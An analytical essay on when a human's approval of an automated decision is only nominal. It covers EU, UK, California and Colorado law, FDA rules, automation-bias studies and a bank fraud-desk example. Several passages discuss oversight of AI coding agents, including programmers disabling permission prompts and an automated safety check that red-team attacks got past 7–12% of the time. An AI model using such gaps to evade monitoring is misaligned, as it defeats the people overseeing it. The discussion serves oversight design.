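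States could discover some of these problems before a war, because Article 36 of the same protocol requires them to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. It is less clear whether this requirement covers decision-support software. The Red Cross argues that it does if the software is part of a weapon or influences how soldiers use one. A legal reviewer who accepted this could ask for the results of a test with planted false targets and refuse to clear the system if its operators had approved nearly all of those targets.

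## When do civilian laws treat a reviewed decision as automated?

A company can have an incentive to avoid the rules on automated decisions, just as an army can have an incentive to keep a weapon out of a senior review. If a decision falls outside those rules once an employee clicks to approve it, the cheapest way to comply is to pay someone to click. Since 1995, European law has restricted decisions made entirely by computers, so regulators and courts there have had to work out when an employee's approval takes a decision outside the rules.

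The main European rule today is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example. The right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

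In guidelines adopted in 2017, Europe's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would exempt any decision that a person touched. They said that a company can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that routinely applying a computer's profiles without influencing the result doesn't count as involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

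Baum and Laux note that many people read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person in the loop. The guidelines also require that person to have influence over the outcome, and someone who approves every case has none.

### How a credit score became a decision

The best-known case on Article 22 is about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells banks scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. The EU's Court of Justice decided it in December 2023 (case C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about them. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had worked out the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

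SCHUFA's software produced the score without human involvement, and a lender decided on the loan. If the lender's refusal was the only decision, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA, and the lender could say that its own staff had been involved. A data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, so the applicant took the authority to court. The German judges asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

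The Court split Article 22 into three conditions and checked each:

1. There has to be a decision. The Court read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability that someone will repay.
2. It has to rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring did.
3. It has to affect the person seriously. According to the German court, a lender that received a low score refused the loan in almost all cases.

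The Court concluded that producing the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person. Its main reason was that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in people's protection. A rejected applicant could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would know, but the rules on automated decisions would not require it to explain. The Court left the German judges to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

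This reasoning avoids having to judge how carefully the lender's staff read each file. The Court treated the decision as made at an earlier step, where no human was involved, so the later approval didn't make it any less automated. The approach also fits the fraud desk's short list, where the software settles some cases before the analyst sees anything.

Whether SCHUFA's score counts as a decision depends on what lenders do with it, which SCHUFA may not know. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another interviews all such applicants and refuses only 40 of every 100. SCHUFA did the same work for both, but its score looks like a decision at the first bank and much less like one at the second. The 98 percent refusal rate also doesn't prove that the first bank's staff were careless, since the score may be very accurate.

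One defense of the judgment is that a rejected applicant needs an explanation of an influential score even if a careful person agreed with it. That seems right, but it makes the SCHUFA case a better guide to when software has enough influence for the rules to apply than to whether a particular reviewer did their job.

In February 2025 the Court said more about what the explanation should contain, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to learn which personal data the check had used and how, in terms an ordinary person could understand. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. If the agency considers some of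 the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

### Uber's human reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had dealt more directly with nominal approval in April 2023. Uber had accused several drivers of fraud and closed their accounts, which ended their work for the company. The drivers said software had dismissed them. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious patterns and that a specialist team investigated before closing an account. A lower court had accepted Uber's explanation in 2021.

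The appeal judges found that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than a symbolic act. They also noted that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. Without better evidence, they treated the dismissals as automated decisions.

This helps drivers who lost their jobs, because they can't see how long a reviewer in another country spent on their file. Uber had the staff records, the software logs and access to the reviewers. The GDPR also requires companies to show that they comply with its data protection principles, which would be very hard to do with a log like Cigna's.

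But a court may find too little evidence of a real review even when one took place. Uber's team may have investigated some of the drivers thoroughly, and its lawyers may have documented this badly. The rule still gives companies a good reason to keep proper records before anyone sues.

### "Meaningful" in Britain, three conditions in California

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision was based on profiling. Profiling means using software to evaluate a person, for instance by predicting their reliability or behaviour at work.

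The Act confirms that a token approval doesn't count as meaningful human involvement, but it doesn't define "meaningful". Ministers can classify particular arrangements as meaningful or not by regulation. The Act's reference to profiling helps a little. If a recruiter sees only a personality score, the decision is clearly based mostly on the profile, whereas a recruiter who has also interviewed the applicant has other evidence to weigh against the score.

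Britain has also made it matter less whether a decision counts as automated. Companies may now make many more decisions by software alone, as long as they inform people and let them respond, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. A British company whose reviewers approve everything can therefore often keep using the software if it offers these safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

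California's definition is more detailed. Its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making, according to the wording in Mondaq's *New California Regulations Regarding Employer Use of Automated Decision Making Technology*. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a comparison for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that a business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For their involvement to count, a reviewer must:

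- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse it, along with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The second condition matters most because it is the only one that depends on what the reviewer does with each decision. A recruiter who has been trained on a hiring tool and is free to reject its advice may meet the other two on their first day, and keep meeting them while accepting every recommendation unread. The second condition excludes this recruiter, as well as a reviewer who studies the software's score carefully but considers no other relevant information.

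None of the three conditions specifies how long a review must take. An official could argue that nobody can analyse an application in two seconds, but a business that gives its recruiters two minutes could probably argue that this is enough. California's rules also apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue or the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households.

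A business that meets all three conditions is exempt from the rules for that decision, so it doesn't have to tell people about the software beforehand or let them opt out of it. This gives businesses as much incentive to fake a review convincingly as to carry out a real one.

### Colorado starts from the opposite assumption

Suppose a hiring manager interviews every candidate, reads samples of their work and also looks at a score from an AI system. In California, the manager's involvement probably puts the decision outside the state's rules on automated decisions. In Colorado, the score is presumed to have influenced the decision unless the employer produces evidence that it didn't.

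Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers software that companies use to "materially influence" important decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and several other services. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, including by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying". The law can therefore apply even if a person makes the final decision. Because the definition includes "constraining", this can be true even when software removes some options and the person chooses freely among the rest.

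It is difficult to prove that a score affected someone's judgment, so the state's Attorney General wrote a presumption into the rules that implement the law. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter, quotes the text adopted on 19 November. An output about a person, such as a score or recommendation, is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the employer reviews it before or while deciding.

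The rules use the hiring manager as an example. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the interviews and work samples. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the presumption stands.

An employer can rebut this presumption by showing that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial information besides the software's output. That person must also have had the necessary expertise, the authority to conduct their own review, and "the time reasonably necessary" for it. A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence.

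The time condition was added late. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two versions of the test, neither of which mentioned time. One version called a factor trivial only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and let companies rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer had recorded a judgment before seeing the output. The other was less strict, since a factor could count as trivial if other information played a significantly larger role. It also gave more weight to the reviewer's expertise and authority than to the order in which they saw the information.

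It is worth recording whether the reviewer decided before or after seeing the score. A manager who writes "hire" on Monday and sees a matching score on Tuesday has much better evidence of independent judgment than one who saw the score first and then found reasons to agree. But a rule requiring reviewers to decide first would make some useful tools pointless, such as software that ranks 2,000 applications so a recruiter knows which to read first.

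### Who objects, and what happens after a rejection

Technology companies wanted a narrower law. The CCIA, a trade association for the computer and communications industries, argued in *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026) that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's. It wanted the rules to presume that a general-purpose AI tool falls outside the law if a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the tool's output. Crenshaw (2026) wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for the US Chamber of Commerce, asking the state to narrow the presumption to match the statute and to give businesses at least twelve months to prepare.

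The CCIA's proposal would have restored the problem Colorado was trying to solve, because a reviewer who approves everything still has full authority on paper. The complaint about cost is more serious. A small landlord who glances at a tenant score and then spends an afternoon checking references now has to document those checks or treat the score as covered by the law. The landlord may find it easier to send everyone the required notices and skip the references.

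Still, the presumption places the burden of proof on the party that can meet it. A rejected applicant can't know what else the recruiter read, but the employer can keep a record of it. The presumption also determines only whether the law applies, not whether the employer discriminated or the decision was wrong.

If the law applies and the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain what role the software played. In its August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law said that this explanation should also describe the role of any human reviewer. In one of its examples, an apartment building tells a tenant that software scored them to set their security deposit and that an employee reviews the score and the data behind it. The tenant would learn that a review took place but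 not how long it lasted.

People can then ask for a "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. The statute defines this review more strictly than most laws define human involvement. The reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and "not default to the system output". According to Staney, the company has 45 days to finish the review and may not use AI to assist in it.

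"Default" describes well what Friday's fraud analyst does, but the statute includes no method for detecting it. An investigator would probably need to plant cases with known errors and check whether the analyst catches them.

Nobody has tested these provisions in practice. Staney reports that the adopted rules are not yet final and that only the Attorney General can enforce the law. Staney also reports that a court order, issued in a challenge by the AI company xAI, has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling. Companies get 60 days to correct a violation.

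The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) takes a position between California's and Colorado's. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* tells agencies that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a use of AI from the stricter rules for "high-impact" systems. But an output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. OPM explains that these steps give the decision its own justification. An official who adopts a ranking without taking these steps has only the software's justification, and may not know what that justification is.

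### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the design of the system as well as the decision. Companies that build "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems for hiring and credit scoring, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

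Article 14 also requires a design that enables overseers to remain aware that they may be prone to automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for people to act on. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 requires a structurally different human role from the one people usually read into Article 22. An overseer under Article 14 doesn't have to approve each decision, but must be prepared and able to intervene effectively. A company could therefore comply with Article 14 and still fall under the restrictions of Article 22. If software rejects job applicants by itself while a well-trained employee watches and can stop it, the employee may be a good overseer, but the rejections the employee doesn't stop are still automated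 decisions.

Awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias. A recruiter could read an on-screen warning about over-reliance every morning and still accept every recommendation. Article 14's requirement that reviewers have a real ability to override the system is stronger, because a badly designed system can prevent even a sceptical reviewer from overriding it. But the article sets no minimum share of the system's mistakes that reviewers must catch, and it doesn't require companies to measure how many they do catch.

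Under the original AI Act, most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards that companies need were not ready.

### When a doctor has no time to check

Under American law, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether the professional using it can check its recommendations. Since 2016, software that gives recommendations to health professionals has been exempt from device regulation if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that the developer doesn't intend them to rely primarily on it.

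The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains the exemption in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. Software that suggests treatments for high blood pressure can qualify if it shows the doctor the patient data and medical guidelines it used. The doctor can then check these against the patient's condition and choose a different treatment. Software for urgent decisions is much less likely to qualify, because a doctor who has to act at once may not have time to review the data and guidelines, even if they are clearly presented.

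The FDA connected this with automation bias in the 2022 version of the guidance. It thought people were more likely to over-rely on software that gave a single answer instead of a list of options, and on software they used in an emergency, when they couldn't consider other information. But in the 2026 version, the FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate.

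A developer whose software fails the test can still sell it, but has to meet the rules for medical devices. For riskier products, those rules include giving the FDA evidence that the product is safe and effective. This is sensible because a doctor with ten seconds can't check the software's output. The FDA doesn't count that doctor's review as a safeguard, so somebody has to examine the software before it reaches the hospital.

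The exemption's weakness is that it depends mainly on the developer's intended use of the software. A tool intended for unhurried treatment planning may be used by a doctor who has forty patients and a minute for each. The doctor may never open the basis for a recommendation, even though the software makes it available on the screen, as the guidance requires.

### The tests side by side

The table compares what counts under each test. The entry for Article 22 includes the authorities' guidelines and the rulings on SCHUFA and Uber.

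| Test | Time | Information | Authority | Influence of the software | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 (EU) | Not mentioned | All relevant data | To change the decision | Whether others draw strongly on a score | The company |
| 2025 Act (UK) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Extent of profiling | The company |
| California | Not mentioned | The output and other relevant information | To make or change the decision | Whether it replaces human decision-making | No presumption either way |
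| Colorado | What the review reasonably needs | Substantial information besides the output | To review independently | Presumed once the reviewer sees the output | The company |
| Article 14 (EU) | Not mentioned | The system's abilities and limits | To override or stop it | Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias | Mainly the system's provider |
| FDA | Urgent use counts against exemption | The basis for the recommendation | Not mentioned | Professionals must not have to rely primarily on it | The developer, in practice |

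Under Article 22 and the British Act, the bank would struggle to show that Friday's fraud analyst, with 30 seconds for forty freezes, gives them more than a token review. A freeze that stops someone paying rent probably affects them seriously enough for these laws to apply, so the bank would need a legal basis for automated freezes and would usually have to offer customers a human review. In California, the analyst fails the second condition because they analyse only the software's output. The bank's best argument would be that California's rules cover only the "provision or denial" of a financial service, and that a temporary freeze is neither.

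Colorado's statute excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so its presumption wouldn't apply to this desk, even though it fits an analyst who sees every score and has no time to look at anything else. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules do reach as far as those two activities. The AI Act also leaves fraud detection out of its high-risk category for credit scoring, so Article 14 probably wouldn't apply either.

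A reason for these exemptions is that a bank that explains exactly why it froze an account may teach a thief how to avoid the next freeze. This justifies keeping some of the explanation secret, but it is a much weaker reason not to have the freeze reviewed afterwards by someone who has time and can call the customer. In Colorado, a customer refused a loan because of a score could ask for that review, but this law would not give the same right to a customer whose rent money the bank has frozen by mistake.

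## Should a nominal approval be repaired or removed?

A bank that discovers its analyst's approvals are nominal can repair them by changing the job until the analyst's answers depend on the evidence. Or it can remove them, either by openly letting the software freeze accounts on its own or by no longer using software to propose freezes. Doing nothing is cheaper, but it leaves customers relying on a check that doesn't happen.

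### Making people judge first

The easiest repair is a rule that the system must never treat silence as approval. If the 30 seconds run out without a response, the account stays open. In *Humanwashing*, a critique of careless use of the phrase "human in the loop", Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) treat it as a basic design question whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or acts only when instructed.

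The rule guarantees that no account freezes without a click, but it can't make anyone read before clicking. No experiment seems to have isolated its effect by changing only the default. It is also the wrong rule where waiting is more dangerous than a false alarm, as in a reactor emergency.

A more demanding repair is to record the analyst's own judgment before the recommendation appears. Researchers call steps like this cognitive forcing functions because they push people to think when they would otherwise act from habit. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and a requirement to consider another diagnosis before accepting the first.

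In an early test with AI advice, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, *To Trust or to Think*) asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photos of meals and replace it. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to do one of three things before seeing the suggestion: wait 30 seconds, click to request it, or give their own answer, which they could then revise.

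| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The obstacles more than tripled the share of people who got the answer right despite bad advice, though people with no AI did much better. Overall scores were almost equal, which implies that the obstacles also led participants to give fewer correct answers when the AI was right (roughly 67 percent correct, against 72). That trade-off may suit someone whose job is to catch errors, but not someone who only wants the most accurate result.

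The three obstacles worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first is better than a forced wait. Participants also tended to like and trust a design less if it made them better at resisting bad advice. An employer who adds such a step should expect complaints, and perhaps workarounds like that of the programmers who switched off their permission prompts.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about whether psychiatric patients might become violent. The steps failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

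In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to use a customised version of the language model GPT-4 on difficult diagnostic cases, either from the start or only after making their own assessment. Doctors who made their own assessment first scored 82 percent and those who could use the AI from the start scored 85 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. But doctors who used the AI from the start did significantly better, by about nine points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

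This result is a setback for the idea that people should always judge first, but it provides little evidence about how well they catch the AI's mistakes. The AI alone scored nearly 90 percent, while doctors without it scored 75 percent, so a doctor who deferred to it would usually do better. The trial didn't report separately on cases where the AI was wrong.

The transcripts also suggested that when the AI received the doctor's answer with a case, it didn't follow its instruction to assess the case independently. A bank that records its analyst's judgment first should therefore withhold that judgment from the software until the software has made its own.

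Designers can also withhold the recommendation in some cases, so that the person has to judge those alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this helped clinicians overall but led them to miss more real problems (false negatives). On the fraud desk, a false negative leaves a thief with access to the account.

### Evidence from outside the software

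An analyst who has to judge first needs information to base that judgment on. Designers often add an explanation of the recommendation, but explanations have a poor record of preventing over-reliance. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations based on the images did not significantly reduce that loss. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone.

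*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI's output the harder it is to corroborate independently. This suggests that an outside check should be easy to make. A button that calls the customer on the number the bank had before the new phone appeared would probably help the analyst more than another paragraph about why the software flagged the case.

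Having a second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* studied AI as one of the readers of photographs of the back of the eye, with arbitration when readers disagreed. It concludes that arbitration can correct the AI's errors only when the human readers don't share them. A fraud analyst who has come to judge fraud much as the software does is therefore a poor second reviewer.

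Experience helps people resist bad advice, but studies disagree about how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of the scans as unremarkable without these false alarms, but 23 percent with them. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable in both cases.

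*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave much less protection. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The very experienced readers rated 82 percent of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 80 to 20 percent.

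The mammogram study may be closer to daily work in one respect. The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, so readers had a reason to trust it before it gave them wrong ones. A fraud analyst whose software has been right all week has the same reason to trust it.

### Fewer decisions and better records

Someone who makes fewer decisions can spend longer on each, and may take larger decisions more seriously. Claude Code users, for example, reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission prompts. But cutting the number of prompts isn't enough by itself. In Yan's experiment, people who saw ten proposed actions caught no more of the unnecessary ones than people who saw eighteen.

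The question put to the analyst also has to change. Suppose nine customers on the list have just bought the same phone. The desk could ask the analyst nine times whether to freeze an account, or ask once whether buying that phone is a good reason for suspicion. An analyst who knows about a recent phone promotion could say that it isn't, and spare all nine customers a freeze. But a wrong answer would affect all nine, so the analyst should have more than 30 seconds to decide.

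The evidence for limiting workload is mostly indirect. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, and the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment made larger errors under time pressure, but neither study tested a cap on the number of cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, so a limit that works in a pathology lab may not suit a bank. A bank could find its own limit by measuring how its analysts' catch rate changes over a shift.

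Hsu and colleagues list signs in the records that could show whether approvals are substantive. The table adds how each can mislead.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to each approval | Whether people had time to read | A reviewer can wait and then click unread |
| Edits | Whether people engage with the details | Many screens allow no edits |
| Rejections | Whether people are willing to refuse | Refusals may be random or mistaken |
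| What the screen named | Whether people could see exactly what the action would affect | People may not look |
| Planted wrong proposals | The catch rate | Planted mistakes may not resemble real ones |

Asking for the distribution of approval times matters because the average can be misleading. Suppose an analyst approves 90 accounts in one second each and spends ten minutes on each of the other ten. The average is about a minute, which seems reasonable, but most of the customers got no review. Rechecking a sample of the approvals would also expose this.

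Hsu and colleagues would make this evidence expire. A bank would have to retest if it changed the model, gave the software new powers or removed an important control. For stronger assurance, an independent assessor would run the tests. These rules are sensible because an analyst who catches one version's mistakes may not recognise the next version's. But Hsu and colleagues report no trial of the planted cases they propose, so nobody yet knows whether a bank can keep such a programme realistic for years.

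### The case against relying on a reviewer

Repairing an approval takes staff, time and constant testing. Critics of human oversight doubt that this effort is usually worthwhile, and some think that promising a human reviewer is itself harmful.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents. The policies restricted decisions made solely by computers, stressed officials' discretion, or required "meaningful" human input. None required agencies to test, before adopting an algorithm, whether people could oversee it.

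Green argues that people mostly can't oversee algorithms effectively. They defer to bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make matters worse. Judges in several parts of the United States have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, raising detention rates. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Checking a prediction can also be harder than making one, especially when an agency bought the software because it predicts better than its staff.

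Green's other objection is that a promise of human oversight makes flawed software look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, the judge's freedom to ignore it isn't enough to justify using it.

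Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before using it. They would have to publish evidence that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it. This evidence would come from experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. The algorithm's proper role would depend on how reliable it is and how much the decision needs individual judgment.

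| | Little need for discretion | Much need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |

The case against nominal approval is not a general argument for autonomy. Green says the answer is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight", and he would leave the decision mainly to people in most of these situations. If an algorithm is badly flawed, removing the nominal approval would mean removing the software too.

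The evidence against reviewers is also more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and accepts that forcing functions can help. These exceptions don't undermine the proposal, because under it each agency would find out whether its own staff can review the algorithm's output effectively.

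A review of more than a hundred studies supports part of the critique. According to Wilson and colleagues, the review, by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people and AI together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them lowered performance where the AI was better than the people and improved it where it wasn't. As a bank's software improves, a reviewer who used to help could therefore begin to make decisions worse. The averages cover very different tasks, though, and few banks know how good their analysts are without the software.

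Anthropic acted on a similar argument when it replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts with an automated check, and in October 2026 it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. If the check keeps blocking actions, the user has to approve them by hand again. The check also overrides the broadest permissions users had given the agent, so it is stricter than they were in this respect.

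Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. This seems reasonable, because someone asked to approve a few serious changes has more reason to read each one than someone asked to approve every command.

### The person nearest the accident

Nominal approval can also harm the person who gives it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the title term for a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. This protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

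One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the filters but kept the reactor running.

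Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automation. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning returned whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. The pilots made a fatal mistake, but other people had chosen their controls and training.

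Elish adds that regulations made the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft even as computers took over more of the flying. Certification rules treated the autopilot as separate software. If it gave the pilot the required time to take over, it counted as working properly, which left only the pilot to blame.

Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detectives should have checked the match, but the people who bought the system and decided how to use it had far more control over how often such mistakes would happen.

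Not every failure produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish thinks this was partly because the technicians couldn't have known, and partly because investigators had spent months looking into the cause before the public heard about it.

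The fraud analyst who approves 40 accounts in 30 seconds is in a worse position than those technicians, because the log makes it look as if the analyst could have known a freeze was wrong. If someone loses their home because of a wrong freeze, the bank can show who approved it and exactly when. The customer also loses, because disciplining the analyst won't change the software or give analysts more time to review each account.

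A nominal approval makes the analyst responsible for freezes that the managers control, which is a strong reason to either repair it or remove it. If the bank makes the approval real, the analyst has enough control to deserve some of the responsibility. If the bank openly calls the freezes automated, responsibility goes to the managers who chose the software and its limits, and regulators can ask how well the software works instead of whether someone clicked.

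An organisation that calls its system autonomous also has to stop relying on a person to step in when it fails. In 2018 an Uber test car that people already called self-driving killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Yet the local police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver may well have been watching a video, but Uber had given her the job of stepping in at the last moment, which people do badly.

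### What a weak reviewer is worth

Defenders of approval can reply that even a poor reviewer catches some errors. Anthropic's testers stopped about one dangerous command in seven, and on a real system each of those commands could have destroyed someone's database. A reviewer who refused the same share of mistaken air strikes would save lives.

A weak reviewer adds much less when an automated check is already in place than when there is none. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check allowed. Requiring both to approve would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11 percent to 10.4 percent, but users would have to go back to answering every prompt.

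The gain can also disappear if managers become less careful because someone is checking. Suppose the bank's software proposes 30 wrong freezes a month and the analyst catches four, leaving 26. The managers then lower the threshold for suspicion, trusting the analyst to catch the extra mistakes, and wrong proposals rise to 35. At the same catch rate, about 30 customers wrongly lose access to their money each month, as many as there would have been with the original threshold and no analyst.

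A better reason to keep the person is that they may be the last one able to refuse. Someone who approves routine proposals without reading them might still balk if the software proposed freezing every account in a town. People can also refuse an order because it is illegal or cruel, and error rates don't measure that. If the bank removes the analyst, a bad update could freeze thousands of accounts before anyone notices.

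Instead of asking for a signature on every freeze, the bank could keep much of this protection by capping the number of freezes per hour and letting staff stop the whole system. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a fully automatic system with a tested way of failing safely may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable human fallback. Their argument works when the system has a safe state to return to. A bank can stop its software and unfreeze the accounts, but stopping an army's software after a missile has hit a school does not undo the strike.

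For attacks like that, admitting that an approval is nominal doesn't justify removing it. The army would have to either defend the whole arrangement as an autonomous weapon, under whatever rules apply to such weapons, or give people the time and evidence to choose the targets themselves. If it can do neither, it should not use the software to propose targets.

An automated check can also fail. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's check with synthetic attacks. The check missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. The stronger version also missed about 2 percent of the attacks that the earlier version had caught. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so the figures don't show how often the check fails in ordinary use.

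A flaw in an automated check can let the same mistake through everywhere at once, whereas careless people tend to miss different things on different days. A thief who discovers the flaw can use it until somebody fixes it. An organisation that replaces its reviewers with an automated check therefore needs to test the check with deliberately wrong cases, as it would test reviewers, and to keep some people who can still judge cases themselves. If no analyst has judged a case for two years, nobody at the bank will be much good at hearing a customer's appeal.

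### What the fraud desk should do

The problem at the fraud desk is that one click approves two actions. Holding four suspicious transfers is urgent and fairly easy to undo. Freezing the whole account is less urgent once the bank has held the transfers, and does more harm if it is a mistake.

Hsu and colleagues grade actions by how easily people can reverse them. They class a hold or a blocked card as partially reversible and a payment that has gone out as irreversible. They consider full autonomy acceptable for card-fraud software, for example, because it has to decide within milliseconds and can act only within rules people set beforehand.

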